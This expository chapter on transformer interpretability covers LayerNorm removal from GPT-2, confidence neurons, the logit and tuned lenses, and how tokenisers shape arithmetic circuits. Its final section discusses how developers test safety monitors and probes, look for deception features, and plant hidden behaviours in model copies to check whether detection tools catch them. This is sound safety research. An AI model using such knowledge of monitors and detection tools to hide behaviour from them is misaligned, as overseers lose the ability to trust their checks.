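The residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so in principle an analyst could split the model's final scores into one contribution per component. LayerNorm prevents a clean split because it divides the stream by its standard deviation, which depends on every component, so a larger output from one shrinks the contributions of all the others. Software can fold LayerNorm's other steps into neighbouring weights, but not this division.

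Suppose the stream has two coordinates and only two components, A and B, write to it. A adds (3, 0) and B adds (0, 4). The normalisation divides the sum by its length, 5, which gives (0.6, 0.8). (RMSNorm differs only by a constant factor.) The output weights multiply the first coordinate by 5 and the second by 0 to get the lead of "Rome" over "Paris", which is therefore 3.

Direct logit attribution (DLA), the usual way of dividing up such a score, holds the scale fixed at 5 and treats the rest as a sum, so A contributes 5 × 3/5 = 3 and B contributes nothing. But removing B and recomputing the normalisation changes the stream to (1, 0) and raises the lead to 5. B was therefore lowering the lead by 2, an effect that DLA does not capture.

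In general, let $r$ be the final residual vector, $c$ one component's output, $\sigma$ the scale and $W_U$ the output matrix. DLA approximates the direct effect (DE), which is the component's effect on the scores without its influence on later layers:

$$\text{DLA}(c)=\frac{W_U\,c}{\sigma(r)},\qquad \text{DE}(c)=\frac{W_U\,r}{\sigma(r)}-\frac{W_U\,(r-c)}{\sigma(r-c)}$$

The two are equal if removing the component leaves the scale unchanged.

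### Taking the layers out

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 Small with a constant, its average over 16 prompts. Replacing all of them at once broke the model, even though the standard deviation varies little between tokens, apart from the first token and end-of-text tokens. The loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, compared with about 3 for a working model.

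Heimersheim therefore froze the layers one by one and fine-tuned the model briefly after each step. He began with the normalisation before the feed-forward blocks, going from the first layer to the last. He then froze the normalisation that feeds the queries and keys, then the one that feeds the values, which was more sensitive, and finally the one before the output matrix. The first token and the end-of-text tokens had a separate constant until near the end. The best run took 1,200 steps, or about 590 million tokens. Its loss on OpenWebText, the fine-tuning data, was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a copy fine-tuned the same way but with LayerNorm kept.

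In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to every size of GPT-2. They kept the order of removal and added a penalty for differences in standard deviation between token positions, because an earlier version without it worked only on GPT-2 Small. The table gives the loss on a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection.

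| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

GPT-2 XL's loss rose by only 0.03 after LayerNorm was removed. Some of the increase comes from fine-tuning itself, which accounts for 0.07 of the 0.08 increase in GPT-2 Large. GPT-2 XL has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but needed only 2.6 times as much fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning for longer did not close the remaining gap in loss to the models with LayerNorm.

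The filtered results leave out one serious failure. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Three of the 10,000 samples caused this. They contained tokens or combinations of tokens missing from the fine-tuning data, such as a tab after a line break, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. LayerNorm gives vectors a fixed size, which limits how extreme the scores can become, and removing it removes that limit. Average loss on ordinary text is therefore a poor measure of what LayerNorm does on unusual inputs.

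Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can perform comparably without LayerNorm, which fits the evidence better.

### Which tools improved

Baroni and colleagues compared DLA with the direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 text sequences. The average error was 49 per cent of the average effect in the original model and 58 per cent in the copy fine-tuned with LayerNorm. It was necessarily zero in the copy without LayerNorm, because a constant scale makes the two formulas identical. The 49 per cent figure is more informative, since it shows how inaccurate DLA is on the GPT-2 that most researchers study.

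DLA is still the better measure for some purposes because its contributions add up to the total score. In the example, A's 3 and B's 0 add up to the total of 3, whereas the direct effects of 3 and −2 add up to 1. Without LayerNorm, the same measure adds up to the total and predicts what removing a component from the final sum would do.

Removing LayerNorm did not clearly improve attribution patching, the gradient approximation that EAP also uses, although many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for its errors. Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 indirect object identification prompts, patching the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small. Averaged over layers, accuracy changed by −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Other nonlinear parts of the model probably cause most of the error, at least on this task.

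Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium eliminated the first token's massive activations but left most attention sinks in place. The length of the first token's vector stays between about 300 and 500, like that of other tokens, instead of growing to about 3,600. The share of sink heads fell only from 55 to 45 per cent. This agrees with the finding by Sun and colleagues that sinks can survive without massive activations, here in a model that originally had both. The penalty on differences between positions would itself discourage massive activations, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it.

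### Neurons that act through the scale

Component B in the example works like a confidence neuron, also called an entropy neuron. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons affect a prediction without favouring any token. They sit in the last feed-forward block and have unusually large output weights, but they write to directions that the output matrix turns into almost no change in the scores. In GPT-2 Small, these directions make up about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, and the confidence neurons write almost exclusively to them.

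When such a neuron is active, it makes the residual vector longer. The final LayerNorm then divides the vector by a larger number, which shrinks all the differences between scores by the same factor. In the example, B reduces the lead of "Rome" from 5 to 3. "Rome" is still the top answer, but the model is less confident in it. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "Rome" would fall from 99.3 to 95.3 per cent.

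To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set single neurons to their average activation and measured the change in loss with and without the LayerNorm scale frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the scale made no significant difference. For six confidence neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, so the finding extends beyond GPT-2. Some of these models use RMSNorm, and one would expect to find the neurons there too if only the division matters.

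Removing LayerNorm is another test of the same account. Baroni and colleagues identified the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium and found the same three in both fine-tuned copies, one with LayerNorm and one without. Fixing all three at their average activation lowered the original model's entropy (how spread out its predictions are) by over 3 per cent but changed its loss by only 0.1 per cent. The effect was smaller in the copy with LayerNorm and absent in the copy without it.

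The inactive neurons still had large output weights and still wrote to the ignored directions, so an analyst who looked only at the weights would label them confidence neurons. But a confidence neuron works through the normalisation layer after it, and only an intervention shows that these neurons do nothing without that layer.

In GPT-2 XL, however, Baroni and colleagues report that disabling the top three neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction. These neurons also do not fully determine how confident a model is. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same confidence neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, although the two differ in confidence.

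### Why the edited models are overconfident

GPT-2 Medium became more confident without LayerNorm. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the confidence neurons explains only part of this change. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three confidence neurons in the copy of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned with LayerNorm, its entropy matched that of the copy without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

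*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) offers another explanation. Doubling the last residual vector leaves the scores unchanged if the model has a final normalisation layer, but doubles every score if it doesn't. If the right token scores 2 higher than the only alternative, doubling the scores raises its probability from 88 to 98 per cent and cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. Training can therefore reduce the loss on tokens the model already gets right by making the vector longer, which makes the model more confident without teaching it anything about the text.

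Kanavalau and colleagues saw this growth when they removed the final normalisation from small models during training, and they largely prevented it with a penalty that kept the vector's scale near a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues' penalty pulls each position towards the current average, which can itself grow, so it may not have prevented the same growth. When Kanavalau and colleagues kept the final normalisation, they could phase out all the others together, and the loss rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 per cent. They ran each of these set-ups with six seeds. The GPT-2 experiments all start from the weights that OpenAI released, so they don't test whether the results hold for other seeds.

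### Whether findings carry back to the original

Disabling the confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 changed its predictions, so they had a real role there. That role depended on a single component, layer normalisation, and the model could learn to work without it with little increase in average loss. A mechanism can therefore be real in one model and absent from another that performs almost as well.

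The edited model differs from the original in its weights as well as its normalisation, because it was fine-tuned, so the copy fine-tuned with LayerNorm is the better comparison. In that copy, the confidence neurons had also weakened and the error of DLA had grown. Comparing the edited model only with the original would therefore have attributed some effects of fine-tuning to removing LayerNorm. The control is still imperfect because it was fine-tuned without the extra penalty.

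Heimersheim proposed that researchers study the edited GPT-2 in place of the original, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether findings would transfer back. Baroni and colleagues also recommend caution. An exact attribution in the edited model is a good hypothesis about the original, but researchers still have to test it by intervening on the original.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, states the same limit for formal proofs. He removed all 25 LayerNorms from a GPT-2-sized model with altered attention and activation functions, and the loss rose by 0.0087. He then replaced some attention heads with short programs and proved that a circuit of three edges closes quotation marks correctly on 1,280 prompts. He calls the verified object "a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model". In a much smaller model, he found that whether a proof succeeds can depend on the training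 run. His checker proved a robustness property for one trained model with a substitute for LayerNorm, but could not decide it for a retrained one. It did prove the property for a retrained model without normalisation.

### The logit lens across model families

The final normalisation also matters for the logit lens, the tool that turns a half-finished residual stream into a provisional prediction. It applies the final normalisation and output matrix to the stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, as if the remaining layers added nothing. With $F_k$ for what layer $k$ adds, the lens and the model's real output are

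$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell),\qquad \text{output}=W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell+\sum_{k>\ell}F_k\Big)$$

The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, where its predictions approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed that it does not work well on several similar models.

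| Model | What the logit lens returns |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Plausible predictions that converge on the final one |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Nothing interpretable before layer 21 on an example text |
| BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M | Often the input token itself, in more than half of the layers |

The lens can systematically favour some tokens even where it gives plausible words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models that Belrose and colleagues compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

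Belrose and colleagues suggest several causes for the logit lens's failure on models such as BLOOM. Later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, so leaving it out gives the output matrix an input unlike any it normally receives. A few coordinates have very large values in some layers but not in others. The directions that carry information also drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for this by fitting a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant $b_\ell$ for each layer, so that $\text{lens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$ matches the final prediction as closely as possible. It was much more accurate than the logit lens across model families. But it corrects for all these causes together, so we can't tell from its success which of them makes the logit lens fail on BLOOM but work on GPT-2. Removing LayerNorm would probably not fix the logit lens on such models, because a constant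 scale does not supply what the later layers add.

Post-norm models need a different correction, which *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* developed for its chess network. Belrose and colleagues left OPT-350M out of their comparison because it uses post-norm, unlike the other OPT models they tested.

A newer alternative is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It multiplies the residual stream at a given layer by the average effect that a small change there has on the final layer, measured over 1,000 prompts. The paper attributes the logit lens's failures in early layers to its assumption that every layer uses the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens still gives noisy results in roughly the first third of the model.

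GPT-2 may be a misleading model for comparing the logit lens with the Jacobian lens. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a self-described beginner found that the logit lens recovered GPT-2 Small's next token better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested. They fitted the Jacobian lens on at most 150 sequences, so the result is weak evidence against that lens. But it is consistent with the view that GPT-2 suits the logit lens unusually well, which would matter because researchers developed many interpretability methods on GPT-2.

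The logit lens is more reliable on some newer models, at least for narrow questions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used it to test whether a model had already settled on the correct answer, and a tuned lens gave the same result at least 99.2 per cent of the time. Patchscopes, which decodes an activation by inserting it into another prompt, agreed with the logit lens only about 75 per cent of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not. A negative result from the logit lens is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one.

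Comparing two conditions in the same model can limit the effect of a biased lens. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied example labels that lead a model to give the wrong answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the lens found the right answer in nearly every case at layers 9 to 11, with either misleading or ordinary labels. By layer 14, it found the answer in 49 per cent of cases with ordinary labels and none with misleading ones. A constant bias in the lens can't explain that difference, and activation patching, which doesn't use the lens, pointed to the same late layers. Pythia showed the same pattern, but with a more gradual change.

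## Tokenisers and arithmetic

A language model outputs tokens as well as reading them, so the tokeniser determines how much of an answer the model has to produce at once. Researchers nevertheless tend to treat it as a formatting step before the model does any work. Its effect on answers is clearest with numbers, which model families split differently. Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 have single tokens for numbers such as 347, while Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen 2 split every number into digits.

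### What the model has to know at the equals sign

A model with three-digit tokens reads "347 + 231 =" as four tokens and has to answer with the single token 578, so it must have computed all three digits by the time it has processed the "=" sign. A model with one-digit tokens reads the same problem as eight tokens. It writes 5, 7 and 8 in successive passes through the network, so at "=" it needs to have computed only the 5.

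The training loss differs in the same way. At each position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{three-digit tokens:}\quad &-\log p(578)\\ \text{one-digit tokens:}\quad &-\log p(5)-\log p(7\mid 5)-\log p(8\mid 5,7)\end{aligned}$$

If a model predicts 579 and only the first two digits are right, it gets credit for them when each digit is a separate token, but not when all three digits form one token. A random guess at the whole answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right either way, but it involves three choices among ten digits with single-digit tokens and one choice among a thousand numbers with three-digit tokens.

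Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that the two models are therefore learning different tasks. Their "minimal computation hypothesis" is that a model computes what its next token requires and is under no direct pressure to compute more. A probe at "=" should then find only the first digit in a model that writes one digit per token, and all three digits in a model that writes the whole number as one token.

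The loss formula doesn't guarantee this. Later positions attend to the "=" position, so training could also lead the model to prepare the 7 and the 8 there and retrieve them afterwards. An experiment is needed to find out whether it does.

### Separating input from output

Existing models with different tokenisers differ in how they both read and write numbers. To separate the two effects, Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with a vocabulary that contains every number from 0 to 999. This let them choose between two number formats for reading and for writing independently, which gives four combinations. All the models had four layers, about 3.4 million parameters and the same training data. The team trained ten seeds of each combination at each of 18 settings of learning rate and weight decay, for a total of 720 models.

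They also reversed the digits, so the example became 743 + 132 = 875 and models with one-digit output wrote the units digit first. That digit depends only on 7 + 1, whereas in the usual order the first digit can depend on a carry from digits the model has yet to write.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the five most accurate checkpoints of each combination to read each digit of the answer from the residual stream at "=".

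| Numbers in the input | Numbers in the output | Correct answers | Digits a probe can read at "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit tokens | One-digit tokens | 100% | Units only |
| Three-digit tokens | One-digit tokens | 98.6% | Units only |
| One-digit tokens | Three-digit tokens | 98.9% | All three |
| Three-digit tokens | Three-digit tokens | 85.3% | All three, units less clearly |

The probe results differed with the models' output format. In models that output one digit at a time, probes on the last layer identified the tens digit with 11 to 12 per cent accuracy and the hundreds digit with 10 to 18 per cent, where guessing gives 10 per cent. In models that output the whole number at once, probes could read all three digits by the last layer.

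Baeumel and colleagues also conclude that the output format determines how well the models learn, but the evidence for this is weaker. The learning curves group by output format at the learning rate and weight decay used for the main comparison, but the accuracies in the table do not. Switching only the input from one-digit to three-digit tokens lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points when the output uses one-digit tokens and by 13.6 when it uses three-digit tokens. Switching only the output lowers accuracy by 1.1 or 13.3 points, depending in the same way on the input. Input and output therefore matter about equally here, and most of the drop occurs when both use three-digit tokens. The best checkpoints for the two combinations that mix one-digit and three-digit tokens also came from a learning rate ten times as high as the one in the main comparison.

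The models are tiny and only add two numbers with a sum below 1,000. The study includes no interventions, so its probes show what a researcher can read from the activations but not what the model uses. Choosing the most accurate checkpoints makes sense, because a probe can't find a digit the model never computes, but it leaves open whether less successful seeds follow the same pattern. The models with three-digit tokens on both sides did not learn the task reliably from every seed.

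### Carries in the usual digit order

People and language models write the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum first, but it can depend on the tens and units digits of the numbers being added. For example, 347 + 231 = 578, but 347 + 261 = 608 because 4 + 6 in the tens produces a carry. In 347 + 253 = 600, the carry starts in the units and passes through the tens. A model with one-digit tokens therefore has to account for any carry before it writes the first digit.

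When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in the usual order, probes could decode more of the later digits at "=". The table gives the probes' last-layer accuracy for models that write numbers one digit at a time.

| Numbers in the input | Second digit, reversed order | Second digit, usual order | Third digit, reversed order | Third digit, usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit tokens | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
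| Three-digit tokens | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

Lookahead appears when the task requires it, even though the loss at "=" depends only on the first digit. The models also seem to represent more than the carry. A probe using only whether the tens digits produce a carry would predict the tens digit correctly at most about 19 per cent of the time, by choosing 0 with a carry and 9 without.

The input format also has a large effect when digits are in the usual order. The selected models in both rows solved every test problem and wrote their answers in the same format, yet the second digit was readable 29 per cent of the time in one group and 69 per cent in the other. This may be because a three-digit input token brings all of a number's digits to the "=" position together. The claim that internal representations depend on the output and not the input therefore holds for reversed digits, but only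 partly for digits in the usual order.

### Arithmetic circuits in Llama 3 and Gemma 2

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) had already looked for digit-by-digit computation in existing models. They ran each model on 1,000 additions without carries and scored every feed-forward neuron by how well its activation at the "=" token distinguished the possible sums at one digit position. A neuron would score highly for the units digit if it responded alike to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both have 7 + 1 in the units, and differently to additions with other units sums.

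They then patched only the high-scoring neurons. Patching the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should make the model answer 573, with only the last digit changed to match 773. The table shows how often these patches produced exactly the intended answer on additions.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
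| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

All three models have three-digit tokens, and each has largely separate groups of neurons for the three digits. The reported rates are best cases, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best for each group. The groups are also large, and in Llama 3 8B they include about 60 per cent of the neurons in the layers examined. Carries appear to come from outside the units group. When the researchers took the units neurons' activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the model's answer moved mainly towards 572, which lacks the carry, and much less towards 582, which includes it.

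*Modular Arithmetic* concludes that circuits for separate digit positions exist regardless of tokenisation, but its results for Gemma 2 9B, the only model with one-digit tokens, look quite different. At "=", Gemma has a hundreds group that spans 70 to 90 per cent of the neurons in each late layer, a tens group that shrinks drastically after four layers, and no units group. The 2026 study simplifies this to a single circuit, but the brief tens group is worth including because a model would need it to check for a carry before writing the hundreds digit.

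This matches the small transformers in the usual digit order, but it comes from one model, and Gemma 2 differs from Llama 3 in normalisation and training data as well as tokeniser. The result also applies only to the "=" position. Gemma has to compute the units digit at some point, presumably just before writing it, so a researcher who looked only at "=" could wrongly conclude that Gemma lacks a mechanism it uses two tokens later.

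### Models depend on the number format they learned

Changing the format of numbers can also change an existing model's accuracy without retraining. GPT-3.5 splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, added commas to make it group from the right, as in 8,302,080. Its accuracy on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent. Other separators worked about as well as commas, which suggests that the grouping was responsible.

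With left-to-right grouping, GPT-3.5's errors followed a regular pattern. When the answer had more digits than either number being added, its digit groups no longer lined up with theirs, and the model got only 8 per cent of the problems right. In nearly all its wrong answers to these problems, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. An analyst who looked for an addition circuit on these problems could instead find a mechanism for coping with misaligned groups.

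In *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, which has tokens of one to three digits, solved 41 of 60 school maths problems normally and 22 when it could write only one-digit tokens. The restriction did not lower the score of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, which always writes single digits. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite no longer solved, a calculator circuit that had been built into its weights produced the right values, but the model made mistakes when it continued from numbers in an unfamiliar format.

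### Which models arithmetic studies include

Researchers who study arithmetic circuits often require the answer to be a single token, so that they can take every measurement at the "=" position. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, require both the operands and the answers to be single tokens. They also test each model only on tasks that it does reasonably well. When they compared circuits for different versions of the same task, Llama 3.1 was the only one of their three models with results for arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) likewise uses only prompts with single-token answers, whether the prompts are in symbols, code or words.

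The single-token rule makes a study cleaner, but it favours models with longer number tokens, because a model with one-digit tokens can meet it only when the answer is below 10. A circuit that produces all of 578 at "=" is good evidence about models with three-digit tokens, but little evidence about Qwen or Gemma, which never have to produce 578 in one step. Baeumel and colleagues recommend that researchers specify the tokenisation when they make claims about how models represent structured outputs such as numbers.

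Few papers do so. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 papers on mathematical or numeric reasoning from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025.

| How the paper treats number tokens | Papers |
|---|---|
| Mentions how its models split numbers | 11 (9%) |
| Compares models with different number tokens without mentioning it | 83 (69%) |
| Uses models of only one type without mentioning it | 20 (17%) |
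| Unclear, because a tokeniser is not public | 6 (5%) |

The survey's counts are approximate because they rely on a keyword search of paper titles and classification by hand. Most of the papers measure performance and don't examine models' internals. The survey doesn't show that tokenisation changed any paper's conclusions. Those conclusions could be anywhere from unaffected to wrong, and the papers don't give the information needed to tell.

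### Models that differ only in their tokeniser

Two recent collections of models come close to isolating the effect of the tokeniser, which a comparison of Llama with Gemma can't do. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters, each with a different existing tokeniser. The vocabularies range from 259 to over 256,000 tokens. The models share their architecture, data sources and starting weights, and a token that appears in several vocabularies starts with the same vector in each of those models. For *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 46 tokeniser configurations, including several ways of grouping digits.

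Even these models can't be trained on both the same amount of text and the same number of tokens. TokSuite trained every model on about 100 billion tokens, which was 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level tokeniser and 471 for Gemma 2's. TokEval instead trained its models on the same text, so the number of training tokens varies.

Researchers have used both collections mainly to study behaviour. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) adds a third collection and compares properties of tokenisers with benchmark scores. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these models' circuits, heads or features. In related work, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) compares a model's activations for different splits of the same word after training with different randomised ways of splitting text.

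The closest comparison of internals is *Convergent Evolution* (2026), which trains models to add six-digit numbers with two tokenisers, one that cuts numbers into three-digit chunks and one that gives most numbers a single token. Only the models with the chunking tokeniser learned number vectors containing waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, similar to those in networks trained on modular addition. A likely reason is that the last chunk of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, so the chunked task includes modular addition. Alternatively, the single-token models may have seen each of the 900,000 six-digit numbers too rarely to learn useful vectors for them.

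Comparing internals across tokenisers is harder than comparing them across seeds. Bali and colleagues matched heads by their attention matrices, whose rows and columns line up only if both models split the text the same way. Comparing activations for whole sentences, as Zhou and colleagues did for models of different languages, would avoid this problem. A study of TokSuite would also need extra seeds to separate the tokeniser's effect from variation between runs.

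It would also be difficult to establish that two models are equally good before comparing how they work. The usual measure is bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that this measure favours some tokenisers over others, though it is supposed to be fair to all of them. On English web text, an untrained model that assigns every token equal probability scores best with a vocabulary of about 24,000.

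### How models put split words back together

Tokenisers also split words into pieces, which a model has to combine before it can use the word's meaning. Researchers call this detokenisation. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split 8,933 words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as single tokens, such as "poor" into "po" + "or". They then measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece and the residual stream at the intact word, near the end of the network. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor", so the model had largely recovered the word, but only 0.48 for "error" when split into "err" + "or".

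They then patched activations from successful splits into failed ones. "Poor" and "error" share their last piece, so any difference must come from the first piece through attention. For such pairs, patching the output of the second layer's attention block closed 53 per cent of the gap on average. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", the same patch closed 1 per cent, while patching the feed-forward block closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore passes on information about the first piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last.

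Busigin and Pinter found both stages in all 12 models they tested, from eight families with different tokenisers. The number of layers involved was 1 to 5 in models with rotary encoding, where attention depends directly on the distance between tokens, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a vector for each absolute position. Differences in tokeniser, model size and activation function did not match this split. However, the models weren't trained as a controlled comparison, and their suggested explanation, that rotary encoding makes it easier to attend to the previous token, is untested.

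The method needs an intact version of each word for comparison, so it can't cover names and technical terms that have no token of their own. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds some signs of detokenisation in the model's weights, without running the model. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) studied words that the tokeniser itself splits and found that the whole word could usually be decoded from its last piece after three to five layers, but that 23 per cent of these words could never be decoded this way.

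Tokeniser differences affect patching experiments like the one on "The Colosseum is in". If one model has a single token for "Colosseum" and another splits the word, the same layer may represent the whole landmark in the first model but only a fragment of its name in the second. If a patch at that layer works in one model and fails in the other, that is therefore weak evidence that the two models recall the city differently.

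## Robustness standards for safety claims

Developers of frontier models already use interpretability evidence when they argue that a model is safe. They can't retrain such a model several times to see which findings recur, but many safety claims don't require this, because the changes a finding has to survive depend on the claim it supports.

### Three kinds of safety claim

A claim that a deployed model has some property is about one set of weights. For example, a developer might claim that a model refuses harmful requests because of a particular direction in its activations. The claim doesn't cover models trained with other seeds, but the finding has to hold when the analysis is repeated on the same weights with new prompts, other reasonable settings and, if the tool is an SAE, other SAE seeds. This is already demanding, since repeated analyses of one model often find circuits that share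 fewer than half of their edges. The finding also has to fit the model's behaviour, so removing the direction should reduce refusals on requests that the developer did not use to find it.

A claim that a monitor will keep working after an update is a prediction about weights that may not exist yet. Studies of other seeds can suggest how often such monitors keep working, but the developer will soon have the new model, and testing the monitor on it takes far less work than estimating a success rate. Truthfulness probes kept most of their accuracy when researchers mapped them to other model families, so it makes sense to try the old probe first, but it still needs to be tested. In practice, the developer can only promise to retest the monitor on every version, using a fixed set of labelled examples and a minimum score set in advance.

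A claim about how a class of models works needs evidence from independently trained copies. If the class includes several architectures, the evidence also has to come from different architectures. For example, testing more pre-norm models could not have shown that attention sinks can exist without massive activations. The claim therefore has to specify what may vary within the class, such as the normalisation, activation function, tokeniser and size.

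### When the method comes from other models

A claim about one model can depend on evidence from other models, because researchers validated the method on those models. Suppose a developer examines a model with an SAE, finds no active feature for deception and concludes that the model is not deceiving anyone. This conclusion assumes that a deceptive model would have shown such a feature. The developer can only have learned that from models already known to be deceptive, so the conclusion also assumes that the finding holds across a class of models that includes this one.

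The objection is much stronger for negative findings than for positive ones. If amplifying a direction makes the deployed model refuse more often, as predicted, the evidence comes from that model. The developer cannot run a comparable test on a feature that the tool did not find, but can fine-tune a copy of the deployed model to hide a known behaviour and check whether the tool detects that behaviour. The copy is more similar to the deployed model than an unrelated model would be, but a planted behaviour may be easier to detect than one that arose in ordinary training.

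A study from Anthropic suggests that this difference matters. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that had all helped investigators in earlier exercises with fine-tuned models. This time, they tested the tools on behaviours that nobody had planted in the models.

The CHIVE system samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model flags anything unexpected. In one case, a model wrote a faulty function for random numbers, apparently because the parameter names misled it. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, for instance by renaming the parameters, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. This produces questions with known answers about whether an edit changes the behaviour.

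A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict those answers from the transcript. In some runs it could also take five readings of the first model's activations, using an SAE, an "activation oracle" that answers questions about activations, or a "natural-language autoencoder" that describes them in words. No tool improved the predictions. This result held for two target models and for predictors from three model families. The tools' outputs usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

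The behaviours tested were mostly simple, and developers use these tools mainly where they can't check the answer by running an edited prompt. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive, rather than concluding that the tools are useless. The study also directly supports the objection, because success on fine-tuned models did not carry over to ordinary behaviour.

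### How many training runs a class claim needs

If a finding holds in a share $p$ of all the copies that a training recipe could produce, the chance that it holds in all of $n$ independent copies is $p^n$. The 95 per cent one-sided lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is exactly 5 per cent:

$$p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/n}$$

For five copies this gives 0.55, because a finding that held in 55 per cent of copies would have a 5 per cent chance of appearing in all five. For the results in the table with one failure, the calculation adds the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none.

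| Copies in which the finding held | Lower bound on the replication rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 9 of 9 | 72% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 92 of 93 | 95% |

Most studies of seeds use three to ten copies of a model. Perfect agreement among so few copies is good evidence that a finding is not a fluke of one run, but it can't show that the finding is nearly universal.

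The bound assumes that the runs are independent draws from the same recipe and that the researchers fixed the test for success in advance. Checkpoints from one run don't count as separate runs. Trott's study of previous-token heads covered 36 models, all trained with the Pythia recipe. Success in all 36 would support a claim about Pythia models of those sizes, but it wouldn't bound the rate among Llama models.

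A lower bound on a finding's replication rate is also invalid if the finding was chosen because it replicated. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, each with a 50 per cent chance of reappearing in an SAE trained with a new seed. If five new SAEs were trained, about 512 features would reappear in all of them by luck. A researcher who picked one of these features and reported a lower bound of 55 per cent would be wrong, and would need fresh seeds to test the feature.

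The same formula applies to test cases. If a monitor catches all 59 independent examples of misuse in a test, we can say with the same confidence that it catches at least 95 per cent of similar examples on the model tested. Testing more examples makes that estimate more precise but provides no information about other training runs.

### Standards that researchers have proposed

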